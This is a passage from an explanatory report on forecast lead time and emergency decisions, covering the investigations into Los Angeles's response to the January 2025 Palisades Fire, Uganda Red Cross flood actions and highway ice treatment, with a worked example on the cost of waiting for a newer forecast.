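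In October 2026, the Fire Safety Research Institute published a 724-page investigation that California's governor had commissioned. It confirmed that city and county agencies had failed to plan, communicate and respond properly (MyNewsLA, *State Investigation Affirms Failures of LA City, County Response to Jan 2025*, 2026). It listed 175 findings and found a series of connected failures rather than a single cause (Carey, *New report details over 200 recommendations after deadly SoCal fires*, 2026). LAFD replied that this "does not lessen LAFD's responsibility for the decisions that were ours" (Firehouse, *LAFD Admits Operational Missteps at Historic Wildfires Following Investigation*, 2026).

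A state audit in December 2026 criticised late evacuation alerts, poor communication and gaps in emergency planning (MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026)). An earlier review for Los Angeles County had traced late warnings to a lack of resources and outdated alert policies, according to Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025). Late alerts could have led to deaths even if every engine had been full.

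Butler, a fire commander who arrived to help on 8 January, went further and told a US Senate committee that the Palisades Fire was preventable. Dealing with the smouldering hillside might have prevented it. It is much harder to show that a different staffing decision would have, because nobody knows how the fire would have spread with 40 more engines in the city.

### Lead time and waiting for the next forecast

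A forecast is useful only if it comes early enough for someone to act on it. In the British trial of rainfall alerts that Coughlan de Perez and colleagues describe, many emergency responders said they needed more than two hours for most actions. But forecasts usually improve as the event approaches, so a service that decides early must rely on less certain probabilities.

| Case | Time from decision to event | Could the service wait for another forecast? |
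|---|---|---|
| Uganda floods | 4 or 7 days | Only while there was still time to complete the action |
| Interstate 90 | 9 to 12 hours | Usually not, but crews could melt ice after it formed |
| Palisades Fire | About 19 hours | Yes, until the outgoing shift went home |

Waiting is worthwhile if the next forecast could change the decision and there will still be time to act. Suppose the county has a 15% forecast in the evening that will change to either 4% or 26% by morning, with equal chances. Calling in the crews that evening costs $20,000, and calling them at short notice the next morning costs $30,000. If the chief waits and calls them only if the forecast rises, the expected cost is $19,000, which is half of $30,000 plus half of the $8,000 expected loss at a 4% risk.

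Calling in the crews in the evening becomes the better choice if crews called in the morning arrive in time to prevent only half of the damage. At a 26% risk, calling them in the morning would cost $30,000 and leave an expected loss of $26,000, a total of $56,000, while keeping them at home would leave an expected loss of $52,000. The chief who waited would therefore never deploy, and would face an expected loss of $30,000 on such days, compared with the $20,000 cost of calling in the crews in the evening.

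The Uganda Red Cross waited as long as it safely could before acting, based on how long each action took. It used forecasts seven days ahead for moving food and four days ahead for digging trenches. It could act that quickly only if it had bought supplies and trained volunteers at the start of the flood season. This preparation can be worthwhile on a weak forecast because it costs little and is useful for months. In 2008, a Red Cross office in West Africa obtained relief supplies early after a seasonal forecast of heavy rain. When floods came, supplies were available in about two days instead of 40.

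The highway managers had less choice because the forecast available at 4 p.m. was usually the last one before they had to decide on the night's treatment. They could still melt ice after a wrong decision, but by then drivers might already have crashed or the road might have closed.

In Los Angeles, commanders made their plan at 3 p.m. on 6 January. The next morning they checked the latest outlook and added a strike team and another group of engines. But forecasts had pointed to extreme danger for days, so waiting for a newer forecast was unlikely to reveal anything that would justify leaving engines unstaffed. Once the outgoing shift had gone home, the department had no effective way to recall those firefighters, and a public appeal for firefighters to call in jammed its phone lines. By evening enough firefighters had returned, but there weren't enough vehicles for them.

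LAFD now recommends considering a staffing meeting more than 24 hours before dangerous fire weather, with daily adjustments if necessary. That would give the department time to arrange crews and correct paperwork errors. Under the city's new rule for red flag warnings, commanders no longer have to decide on the morning itself whether to keep the outgoing shift.
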